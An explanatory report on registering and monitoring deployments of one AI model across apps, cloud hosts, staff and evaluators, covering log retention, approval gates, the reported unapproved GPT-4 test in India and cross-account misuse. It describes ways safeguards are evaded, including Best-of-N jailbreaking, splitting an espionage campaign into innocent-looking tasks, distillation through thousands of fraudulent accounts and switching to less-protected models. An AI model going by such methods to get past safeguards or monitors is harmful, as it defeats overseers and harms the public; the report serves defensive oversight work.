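# Tracking safety-relevant deployments of one AI model across internal teams and partner channels

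## One model and the channels it runs through

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text. It answers requests in words or code and can operate other software. Its developer, the company that trains it and sets the terms of its use, usually offers it in several ways at once. The public uses it through an app. Businesses build it into their own software, either by connecting to the developer directly or by renting the model from a cloud platform such as Amazon's. The developer's own staff also use it, and outside organisations test it for dangerous abilities. Each of these routes is a channel, with its own accounts, its own records and its own rules about who may read those records.

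Harm can arise on any channel. People misuse models, for instance to write malware or commit fraud, and a model using tools on a long task can do damage that nobody asked for. In both cases, the channel used for the activity has traces of it in its records. Sometimes the traces are spread across several channels, and each channel's records contain only some of them.

### Model, version, product and deployment

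A model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and the software that runs them. Developers revise their models often, and each revision is a version. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has released three versions of Claude Fable since June 2026. Its *Covered Models* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the newest dated 9 November. Anthropic calls a model "covered" if it is capable enough to need additional safeguards, meaning measures that block or detect harmful use.

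According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology, and is generally available, while Mythos is available only to approved partners.

A product is the software through which someone uses a model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a product that can reach Claude through Anthropic's own API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) or through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for renting models. The connection determines which company has the record, so if two programmers type the same instruction into Claude Code, one may leave a record with Anthropic and the other with Amazon.

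A deployment is one version of a model, available to a defined group of users through one channel with one set of safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 for Amazon Bedrock customers is one deployment, and the same version in the Claude app is another. Cloud companies often use the word more narrowly. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a "deployment" in Foundry, Microsoft's counterpart to Bedrock, as an instance of a model that a single customer sets up and names.

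### One request, six routes

When a person asks a question in the Claude app, they use an Anthropic account, and Anthropic runs the model and stores the text. Classifiers, automated systems that label a prompt, output or action as harmful or not, check the exchange as it happens. This use is easy to track because one company has the account, the conversation and the result of every check.

A business that connects directly to Anthropic's API, which Anthropic sells as Claude Platform, holds its account as an organisation. Anthropic again runs the model and the classifiers, but it is further removed from the individual user, because one account may carry requests from thousands of employees or clients, all under the business's name.

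A cloud company that runs the developer's model for its own customers is a host. A request to Claude on Bedrock goes to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which checks the customer's identity, runs the model, sends the bill and keeps the record. For the Fable models, AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS may itself review the content and that Anthropic does not receive it.

The company that bills the customer may not be the one that holds the record, though. AWS also sells a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, for which AWS handles sign-in and billing while Anthropic runs the service and processes the prompts and answers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Google Cloud likewise offers Claude in a Google-managed and an Anthropic-managed form. In Foundry, the customer pays through Microsoft and Anthropic runs the model. A customer that signs up for Claude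 Platform on AWS always gets a new Anthropic organisation, separate from any it already had, and can send traffic through both in parallel, so one customer can look like two even on systems that Anthropic operates.

Customers also build their own products on a model. *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (Center for American Progress, 2024) gives the example of Snapchat's chatbot My AI. The end user had an account with Snap, and Snap, the customer, had an account with OpenAI, the model's developer. The paper points out that in arrangements like this, the developer may have no relationship with end users. Someone who wanted to report a harmful answer in My AI could report it only to Snapchat, and OpenAI did not require its customers to forward such reports. Developers now have some ways to narrow this gap. For example, Anthropic's *User Profiles* lets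 a customer register the people or companies it serves, so that each request can identify the one it is for. If the customer's product runs on Bedrock, the chain has four parties (end user, customer, host and developer), and each knows the parties next to it best.

The developer's own staff skip most of this. A researcher may talk to an unreleased version or run an agent, which is a model with tools and permission to take many steps on its own. This use can be hard to track even though the developer is account holder, operator and reader of the record. No customer agreement governs it, an agent may send requests for hours without a person initiating each one, and the only trace may be an experiment log that nobody outside the project has a reason to open.

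An outside evaluator, such as a government institute or a research non-profit, gets access to the model by agreement. In some cases it gets access before release and with safeguards reduced, so that the tests show what the model can do. The evaluator often runs the test environment, a set of computers where an agent can attempt tasks such as a break-in. The developer may then have the prompts and outputs, while the evaluator has the record of what happened on the machines.

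The entries below show roughly which channels Claude Fable ran through in November 2026. Anthropic's list of surfaces includes only those open to customers, so the entries for staff, agents and evaluators describe in general terms what developers usually do.

| Channel | Who holds the account | Who runs the model | Safeguards | Who can read the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude app | The person using it | Anthropic | Anthropic's classifiers and usage policy | The user; Anthropic |
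| Claude Platform (direct API) | The customer | Anthropic | Anthropic's classifiers and usage policy | The customer, if it keeps logs; Anthropic, under access controls |
| Claude Platform on AWS | The customer, through AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's classifiers and usage policy | As for the direct API; AWS has billing and identity data |
| Amazon Bedrock | The customer, with AWS | AWS | Anthropic's classifiers and usage policy; AWS's abuse detection | The customer, if it keeps logs; AWS |
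| Google Cloud (Google-managed) | The customer, with Google | Google | Anthropic's classifiers and usage policy; Google's abuse monitoring | The customer, if it keeps logs; Google; Anthropic's access is unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry | The customer, with Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic's classifiers and usage policy | The customer, if it keeps logs; Anthropic |
| A customer's product | The end user, with the customer | Whoever runs the customer's own channel | Those of that channel, plus any the customer adds | The customer; whoever can read that channel's record |
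| Developer's staff and agents | The developer | The developer | Set by the developer, often per project | Units with access to the internal logs |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator, by agreement | Usually the developer | Agreed for the test | Developer and evaluator, a part each |

The entry for Google is unclear because Google Cloud tells customers they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud.

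Anthropic says that, by default, no employee can read stored conversations from business customers whose data was previously deleted immediately. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example after an automated system flags something as potentially harmful, and a tamper-proof log records all access.

### The units inside a developer

A developer is not a single reader either. Companies draw their internal boundaries differently, but the division of labour tends to be similar.

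Product teams build and run the apps and the API. Their records are usage counts, error reports, account settings, billing data and comments from users. Research teams train and test models, and they keep experiment logs, evaluation results and transcripts of what agents did. Partnership teams deal with hosts, resellers and evaluators. Their records are mostly contracts, names of contacts, and lists of who may use a restricted model such as Mythos and on what terms, and they rarely include conversation transcripts.

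Security teams defend the company's own systems and keep logs of sign-ins, network traffic and credential use. Trust-and-safety teams enforce the usage policy. They work with classifier scores and flags, and they keep case files on suspicious accounts and a history of warnings and bans. A flag is a classifier's mark on one request or session that nobody has yet confirmed as misuse.

Suppose a criminal steals a business's API key and uses it to write ransomware. The product team sees a jump in usage. The security team sees the key in use from an unfamiliar network. Trust and safety has a handful of flags on an account with a clean history, and a partnership manager has an email from a reseller whose client is disputing a bill. Each of these has an innocent explanation, but the four together are hard to explain innocently.

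### Logs, metadata and how long they last

What these people can find out depends on what the company recorded and how long it kept the records. OpenAI sorts its API data into three categories that are also useful elsewhere. Abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Application state is the data a feature must store to work, such as a conversation the customer wants to resume later. System data covers account details, usage statistics and billing, and contains no customer content.

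Metadata is information about a request other than its text, such as which account sent it, when, to which model, how long it was and what score a classifier gave it. Metadata can go to places where the text may not. Foundry customers can run some Claude models, though not Fable, on Microsoft's infrastructure. According to Anthropic, the prompts and answers it retains then stay on that infrastructure, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's systems elsewhere. From this metadata alone, Anthropic could count how often an account set off a classifier.

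The retention period is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it. Thirty days is common. OpenAI keeps API abuse logs for up to 30 days by default, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs of Covered Models for at least 30 days, and AWS and Google each keep Fable records for up to 30 days. Flagged material is kept longer. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven years.

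These numbers determine what an investigation can recover. An investigator who learns of a hacking campaign in its sixth week will generally find the text from the first days only if a classifier flagged it at the time. After two years, the investigator may find only a score.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the company that serves the model does not keep prompts and outputs after processing a request. AWS describes ZDR as keeping this data out of its durable storage and not sharing it with the model's developer. Some customers want this, and those with strict privacy or regulatory duties have good reasons to ask for it. Anthropic offers ZDR for eligible APIs and certain business uses of Claude Code, but not for its chat apps.

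Zero data retention (ZDR) still allows some monitoring and storage. Classifiers can check each request in real time, as Anthropic's do. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps an image for manual review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, and some of its API features still store application state. OpenAI's exclusion also applies to customer content, which its documentation distinguishes from account, usage and billing data.

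ZDR does remove the ability to look back over many requests together. Anthropic gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Any one of them may look like a clumsy question, but the attack is recognizable when the requests are viewed together. For this reason, Anthropic made retention a condition of using Covered Models, with a temporary exception for some customers.

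Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* advises customers to keep at least the last 30 days of their own logs. These logs help when someone has stolen a customer's key, but not when the customer is responsible for the misuse.

### Downloadable weights

All of this assumes that a company runs the model for its users. Some developers instead publish their weights; in 2024 the Center for American Progress named Meta's Llama 3.1 and BigScience's BLOOM as examples. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines without an account, and can leave out any classifiers they don't want. The developer cannot withdraw copies that people already have, and it gets no logs or metadata from them, so no complete record of the model's use ever exists. If a cloud company runs the same weights for paying customers, that company may have records, but the developer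 has no automatic right to them.

When a model is available only through accounts, most of the record of its use exists for at least a month. Anthropic has the widest view of Claude Fable's use, but conversations on Bedrock stay with AWS, and the people using a customer's product may be unknown to both companies. Anyone with a wider view could also read the confidential work of hospitals and law firms that have done nothing wrong. Someone whose job is to close abusive accounts may need only the account number and a reason.

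## What counts as a safety-relevant deployment, and how to register it

A company has to know what deployments it has, and which are safety-relevant, before it can decide who should see which record. A deployment is safety-relevant if its users, safeguards, tools or observed behaviour could lead to serious harm, such as deaths, large thefts or damage to infrastructure, whether or not any harm has occurred.

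Any one of those features can be enough to make a deployment safety-relevant. A model with its hacking safeguards off qualifies even if only five trusted people use it, and so does an ordinary coding agent that holds an administrator's password. A deployment that looked harmless at launch can qualify a month later, when users start to report that the model threatens them.

The word "could" makes this definition too broad. A capable model could contribute to serious harm in almost any deployment, and a label that applies to every deployment is useless. A developer can avoid this by writing down simple tests in advance. For example, a deployment might qualify if a safeguard is switched off, an agent can reach the internet without supervision, or people outside the company can use an unreleased version. These tests are crude and will catch some harmless deployments, but an unnecessary review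 seems better than leaving a safety-relevant deployment unreviewed.

### Violations, incidents, near misses and campaigns

A deployment is a standing arrangement, so it exists before anything goes wrong. Most other terms in use describe something a person or model did.

Suppose a developer offers a coding agent to businesses, and an employee of one customer asks it to write a program that reads a colleague's email. This is a policy violation, a use that breaks the developer's terms. The model refuses and nobody is hurt, and many violations are just as minor.

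An incident is an event that causes harm, such as an agent deleting a clinic's appointment records so that patients miss their treatment. Laws that require companies to report incidents set their own thresholds. If the agent issues the same command and it fails only because a backup program happened to have locked the files, the event is a near miss. The developer learns the same thing about its agent in both cases.

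A misuse campaign is a series of uses by one actor for one purpose, such as extorting twenty firms over two months. It may run through several accounts and channels, and it might not include any request that looks like a violation on its own.

Violation counts are an unreliable way to find dangerous deployments because they depend on how each deployment is monitored. Companies already have these counts, but a deployment without classifiers produces no flags, so it would rank last even if it were dangerous.

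### What to count

The size of a problem also depends on the unit used to count it. Suppose a fraud gang opens 40 accounts, 30 in a developer's app and 10 with a cloud host, and sends 6,000 requests in a month. Half the requests are for emails that impersonate banks, and half are for fake job offers. Classifiers flag 90 requests. The developer's trust-and-safety team traces the flags to 28 of the app accounts and closes them.

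If we count requests, classifiers flagged 1.5% of the gang's traffic. If we count accounts, 70% were removed, but an investigator would count one actor and two campaigns, both still running on the remaining 12 accounts. An engineer would count two deployments, the app and the hosted version, each with classifiers that missed nearly everything.

All of these figures are correct, and each is useful for a different decision. Requests are the right unit for adjusting a classifier, while accounts are right for enforcing the rules. Finding out whether the gang has stopped requires counting actors or campaigns. The deployment is the unit that a company can fix, restrict or withdraw. People make mistakes when they use a figure in one unit to answer a question about another, for instance when an executive hears "70% removed" and concludes that fraud has fallen by 70%.

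Counting accounts can also understate how many people are affected, since closing one business account can cut off thousands. Accounts are of little use for tracking harm caused by the model itself, because a developer's research agents may all run under one set of credentials and there may be no hostile person to find. Such harm is better tracked by deployment and by individual agent run.

If all three versions of Claude Fable ran on all six of the channels that customers reach directly, there would be 18 deployments, not counting those for staff, research agents or evaluators. Treating each customer's settings as a separate set of safeguards would raise the number into the thousands, and nobody would keep a list that long up to date.

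A workable rule is to open a separate entry when a difference would change who has to act or what they could find out. Two customers that differ only in their spending limits can share an entry, but a customer with zero data retention needs its own because there would be no conversations to search after an attack.

### Hard cases

A deployment can be safety-relevant even if it caused no incident and could hardly be called a near miss. Suppose a team launches a model without the approval its company requires, and nothing comes close to going wrong. Whether the launch is safety-relevant depends on the model. An unapproved spelling corrector is little more than a breach of procedure. Giving the public an unreleased frontier model does count, because nobody had established before launch that it was safe, and the company learned that only from the public's use of it.

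A version of this case came up in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, to assume that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, the Piedmont Exedra reported. His opinion rested on assumed facts and concerned how a board should treat a chief executive, but the same reasoning applies to the deployment itself, because a good outcome does not show that anyone had grounds to expect it.

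A thief may steal the credentials of a customer that has passed every check. The deployment's version, safeguards and approval stay the same, and only the description of its users becomes false. The thief's requests are policy violations, though not by the customer, and they may be part of a campaign. The deployment may have been safety-relevant even before the theft. If the customer had access to a version with fewer safeguards, anyone who obtained its key would have that access too, so the developer should have assessed the people who could plausibly get in as well as those named in the contract.

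When a developer lends an outside evaluator a model with reduced safeguards, the deployment is safety-relevant from its first day, even though everyone involved is doing what they agreed to do for the sake of safety. The label is based on what the arrangement makes possible and doesn't imply wrongdoing. Some evaluators may still resent being listed alongside suspicious activity, and they could become less willing to help if the developer handles the label clumsily. Labeling the deployment gives the developer a reason to record when the loan ends.

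### The register

A deployment register is a maintained list of every deployment of a model, with each deployment's owner, safeguards and monitoring. It should include deployments that nobody considers safety-relevant, if only in a line or two, because people change their minds about which ones matter.

The two entries below and the models they describe are invented. The first covers Heron 3.1, which a cloud host runs for its business customers. The second covers an unreleased successor, which the developer has lent to an outside laboratory to test the model's hacking ability.

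| Field | Hosted deployment | Loan to an evaluator | Question it answers in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 3.1 | Heron 4, preview of 2 May | Which other deployments may have the same fault? |
| Channel | Cloud host's platform | Laboratory's test environment, through the developer's API | Whose systems is it running on? |
| Users | About 2,000 businesses; the host checks identity | Six named laboratory staff | Who could be doing this, and whom should we warn? |
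| Safeguards on | Hacking and biology classifiers; host's abuse detection | Biology classifiers; named accounts; spending cap | What should have stopped it? |
| Safeguards off | None | Hacking classifiers | What was never going to stop it? |
| Tools and network access | Whatever the customer connects | Command line on 40 test machines; no internet (laboratory checked on 9 May) | What could it have reached? |
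| Approver | Release committee, 3 March | Head of safety research, 10 May | Who knows why we allowed it, and on what conditions? |
| Owner | Cloud partnerships lead; on-call number | Evaluations manager; named deputy | Who can switch it off now? |
| Location of logs | Host's storage, 30 days | Prompts and outputs with the developer; machine logs with the laboratory | Where is the evidence, and when will it disappear? |
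| Who may read them | Host's abuse team; the developer sees only classifier totals | Two developer staff; the laboratory's team | Who can open the evidence tonight? |
| Monitoring coverage | Classifiers check every request; nobody compares customers | Staff review 5% of sessions | How much does the absence of alerts tell us? |
| End date | Review on 3 September | 31 May; access stops automatically | Should it still be running? |

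Suppose that on the evening of 24 May a shipping company reports that a program breaking into its servers seems to be using Heron, but the company cannot tell which version. The developer's on-call engineer searches the register for deployments with the hacking classifiers off and finds the loan. Its entry records that the machines had no internet access when they were configured on 9 May. That would rule out the loan if it were still true, but the engineer cannot tell whether it is. So the engineer calls the evaluations manager, who suspends the laboratory's access while its staff check their machine logs.

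If the developer finds nothing in those logs, it will suspect the hosted deployment, where it cannot read the conversations. It then has to give the host's abuse team something to search for, such as the times of the attack, before the 30 days run out.

The approver and owner have separate fields because they are often different people. The approver can explain the decision to approve the deployment, but may leave the company within months. The owner needs the authority to turn the deployment off at any hour without calling a meeting.

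The coverage field is the easiest to fill in badly, and an entry of "Monitored: yes" is close to worthless. In the loan, staff review 5% of sessions. If they choose sessions at random and always recognise harmful activity, the chance that they miss all of *n* harmful sessions is 0.95ⁿ, or about 36% for 20 sessions. If they recognise only half of the harmful sessions they review, the chance of missing all 20 rises to 0.975²⁰, or about 60%, so an engineer can't treat a fortnight without detections as proof that nothing happened. The hosted deployment has full coverage of single requests but none of patterns across customers, and its entry has to give both facts.

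A register contains no conversations, so it avoids most of the privacy problems of pooling logs. It is still sensitive, because a list of every place where a model runs with its safeguards off would be very useful to an attacker. A developer therefore has good reason to show most staff only the entries they need, although the on-call engineer needs the whole register.

### Approval gates

The obvious time to write an entry is when somebody approves the deployment. An approval gate is a point where a launch has to wait until a named person or committee agrees to it. Some gates are only rules that staff are supposed to ask first, while others are enforced by the serving system, which will not issue credentials for a deployment without an approval number.

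An approval gate supplies most of the register's fields with little extra work, because applicants already have to describe the version, the users and the safeguards. But if entries come only from approvals, the register will miss deployments whose teams skipped the gate because they were in a hurry, misunderstood the rules or expected a refusal. Those launches have had the least scrutiny, and nobody reading the register can tell that they are missing.

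The best-known example of the problem reportedly occurred in 2022, with a gate of this kind that Microsoft and OpenAI ran together.

### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and was building OpenAI's models into its own products, including the Bing search engine. The two companies reviewed new models through a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a 2023 statement on its safety policies, Microsoft said that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and that certain levels of capability triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". It also said that several models, including GPT-4, had gone through the process. Putting an OpenAI model into Bing looks like a clear case of downstream deployment.

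In February 2023, soon after Microsoft released a new Bing chatbot to a limited group, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney and said it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot's strange behaviour months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". The statement did not make clear whose models they were or whether later tests had used newer ones.

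The allegation about the safety board became public in June 2024, in a New York Times article by Roose that the NZ Herald republished. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the paper that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He also said that the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

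Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this. He said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. The mention of a predecessor is odd because Microsoft had said the year before that the joint board's processes dated to 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them. Perhaps the body changed its name or membership in between, but it is hard to tell from the two statements which committee was supposed to have approved what.

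OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the joint safety board and could dismiss Altman, reportedly learned of the test by accident. According to Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, an independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, identifies the director as Tasha McCauley and quotes Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, as saying that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

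The directors had another reason to doubt what they were told about reviews. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told them the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

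Microsoft may have later reversed its denial. Madhyamam reports that, after a 2026 New Yorker investigation, Microsoft confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. According to the same article, OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance, and OpenAI's leadership was not told. These claims are consistent only if the people at OpenAI who gave the advice did not tell their leadership, which is possible.

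The Musk trial added sworn testimony, though it was more about candour and safety reviews in general than about India. Courthouse News reported that jurors watched recorded depositions from Toner and McCauley. Toner said safety had lost priority as OpenAI moved away from its purely nonprofit structure. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, according to the Piedmont Exedra's account of the same day. Particle News' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed to go before the safety board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the India deployment among the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in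 2023.

Microsoft probably did test GPT-4 in India without clearance, but it is much less clear who at OpenAI knew beforehand. Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him. Hagey's reporting draws on insiders and supports the main points: the model was GPT-4, it went out without the safety board's approval, and the directors were not informed. Microsoft's reported confirmation would settle that the model was GPT-4, but the only source for it here is Madhyamam.

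A register built from the safety board's approvals would have had no entry for this test. The board reportedly learned of it from complaints about the chatbot, and McCauley from a remark after a meeting. A record at Microsoft of which model version was answering Bing users in India on which dates could have settled the later dispute in minutes. It would have included an entry for the deployment with the approver's field empty, which someone could have noticed.

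### Finding what skipped approval

A register therefore also needs entries from the systems that run the model. Serving logs show which versions are answering requests. Security teams know which credentials exist, and finance teams know who is paying for computing power. Someone can compare these records with the register every day and investigate any running deployment that has no entry. Most mismatches will be typing errors and forgotten experiments.

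Checking the register against serving logs works well inside one company but poorly between two, because a host that runs the model owns the logs. The developer can check its register against them only if the contract requires the host to report every version it runs and for whom, including tests on the host's own products. A technical gate has the same limit. The developer can refuse to issue credentials for its own API, but a partner that already has a working copy of the model does not need them.

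Strict gates also make the register less complete. If approval takes six weeks, people will look for ways around it. One remedy is to separate registering from approving. A team could open an entry in five minutes with "approver: none yet" and receive credentials for a small internal trial, while a launch to outside users would still need the committee's approval. Some teams would abuse this, but their deployments would still be registered.

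### Bank inventories and misuse guidance

Banks have kept lists of their models for years because a faulty loan-pricing formula can lose a great deal of money before anyone notices. In April 2026 the three main US federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a comprehensive inventory of models, both in use and under development, as common industry practice. It does not prescribe the fields, but an effective inventory has enough information for the bank to understand its risks, both for each model and in aggregate.

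In the guidance, aggregate risk includes the risk that several models fail together because they share data, assumptions or methods. This concern is stronger for a language model, since every deployment of one version has the same weights. A trick that gets past the model's own refusals in one channel will probably work in the others, unless a safeguard there blocks it.

The guidance also handles urgent launches sensibly. Validation, an independent check that a model performs as expected, generally comes before first use. If an urgent business need prevents this, the bank can still use the model, but it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The exception is then on record, and someone has to manage it.

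Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. If Kokotajlo's account is right, the Deployment Safety Board lacked that standing, since the rollout continued after the board learned of the test.

The banking approach to judging a model's materiality works poorly for AI deployments. The Federal Reserve treats a model as more material the more it affects business decisions, and suggests portfolio size as one measure. A developer that similarly ranked its register by number of users would put some of its riskiest entries last. The loan to six evaluators, for example, would rank far below a deployment with 2,000 business customers.

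The guidance also does not apply to language models, even inside banks. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but says a bank's general risk management should still determine what controls these tools need. It is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and departing from it does not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) issues the same guidance to national banks. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators also plan to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

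The second draft of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dated January 2025, covers how developers of powerful general-purpose models can assess the risk of misuse before deployment and gather and respond to information about misuse afterwards. A register can connect these two tasks. Its fields for users, safeguards and tools record what the developer assumed at launch, so whoever investigates a later case of misuse can check which assumption failed.

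Some of these fields are already public for some deployments. A customer could use Anthropic's pages on its Covered Models to fill in perhaps half an entry for Claude Fable on Bedrock, including the version, the channel and how long logs are kept. The pages do not cover deployments to staff, research agents or evaluators, where safeguards are most likely to be off. A developer has good security reasons not to publish those entries in full, but it could still publish how many there are and how many are past their end date.

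## Linking activity across accounts and channels

A register lists deployments one by one, but a fraud gang or a spy agency can use several of them at once. To find out what such a group is doing, a company may have to pool records, which means analysing records from several channels together, whether or not anyone copies them to one place. Pooling exposes many innocent people's conversations to more scrutiny, so it needs a good justification. The usual argument has four steps:

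1. Some serious misuse takes many requests.
2. Some of it runs through several accounts or channels.
3. Each part can look harmless on its own.
4. So separate monitors miss some misuse that a joint monitor would catch.

The conclusion is easy to accept because it is only about "some" misuse. How much data a developer should pool depends on how much more misuse the developer would catch and how many honest users it would wrongly suspect.

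### Misuse that takes many requests

Any long task takes many requests, and an attacker has a further reason to split one up, because each piece can look innocent. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets, and separate software divided the work into small jobs that resembled defensive security, such as mapping a system or checking credentials. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

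Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the general claim that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. The company was explaining to businesses why it wanted to keep their data, so it had a reason to stress this.

No company appears to have published what share of serious misuse takes this form. Threat reports are a poor guide because companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents them as the most notable and novel rather than typical. A long campaign can include a single request that reveals it. One Russian espionage group in that report had AI agents rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it, and a monitor might well catch that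 from one session.

### Misuse that runs through many accounts

The best evidence on linking accounts comes from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects when a competitor covertly distils its models, arguing that the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping this.

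Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, the company had accused seven Chinese labs, and the numbers were much larger.

| Lab | Anthropic's disclosure | Period | Exchanges | Accounts, where given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | |
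| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
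| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Some of these campaigns would have been much easier than others to detect from a single account. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot's ten-day operation forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. Those requests averaged fewer than six per day for each of its 5,380 accounts, about what one might expect from someone using Claude for everyday tasks.

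These are allegations, and Anthropic describes the kinds of evidence it has but does not publish the evidence. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three labs named in February had responded by publication. A Reuters report in September, The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), attributed the figures to Anthropic. Just Security reports some outside support: OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs. Anthropic also says that in some cases industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms.

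Distillation also makes the case for linking accounts look unusually strong. A lab that wants training data needs millions of answers and therefore thousands of accounts, while someone planning a poisoning may need a dozen answers and one account. The figures show that a determined group can run thousands of accounts, but they don't show that the most dangerous users spread their activity this way.

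In Anthropic's other cases, the activity was not always spread across accounts. One group of criminals stole API keys from an AI vendor and automatically switched from their own keys to the stolen ones, then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. A lone political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. But when Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency, it found a single Claude account behind them. Pooling Claude accounts would have added nothing in that case, because the operation was spread over websites and social media instead.

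Other companies have published on related activity. Brown and colleagues list OpenAI's October 2025 threat report and Google's November 2025 report among the disclosures that feature distributed misuse prominently. Google also released a tracker on distillation in 2026. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of hijacking hotel Wi-Fi to steal data and deliver malware. Anthropic had watched the Russian espionage group use this method. An AI developer can observe an attacker building tools, while a security company is more likely to find them once they are in use.

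### Misuse that crosses channels

There is much less evidence that misuse crosses channels. The only explicit public case seems to be Anthropic's description of a type of network, rather than of a single investigation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so labs there use proxy services that resell it. According to Anthropic, these services run networks of fraudulent accounts that spread traffic across its own API and third-party cloud platforms. Anthropic does not name the platforms or give the share of traffic on each.

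Moonshot's earlier campaign may be a second case. Anthropic said the campaign used hundreds of accounts "spanning multiple access pathways", and that this variety made it harder to recognise as one operation. The "pathways" could be several clouds. They could also be several kinds of Anthropic account, because Anthropic uses the word elsewhere in the post for its education, security research and start-up programmes.

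Few such cases are public, perhaps because attackers rarely change channels, or perhaps because nobody is in a position to notice when they do. A developer that cannot read conversations on a host's platform will mostly document what happened on its own platform. The low count is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare, and it is not evidence that such misuse is common.

Attackers can respond to a block by switching accounts or models. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool. Zhipu's staff tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US lab's leading model, which they judged less protected. A team that monitored only Fable would have recorded the abandoned attempt as a success for its safeguards. Some attackers would probably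 switch channels as readily as models, but this is an inference.

### Parts that look harmless

Anthropic has published an approximation of one distillation prompt, in which the sender asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any business might send a prompt like this, so the distillation pattern appears only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

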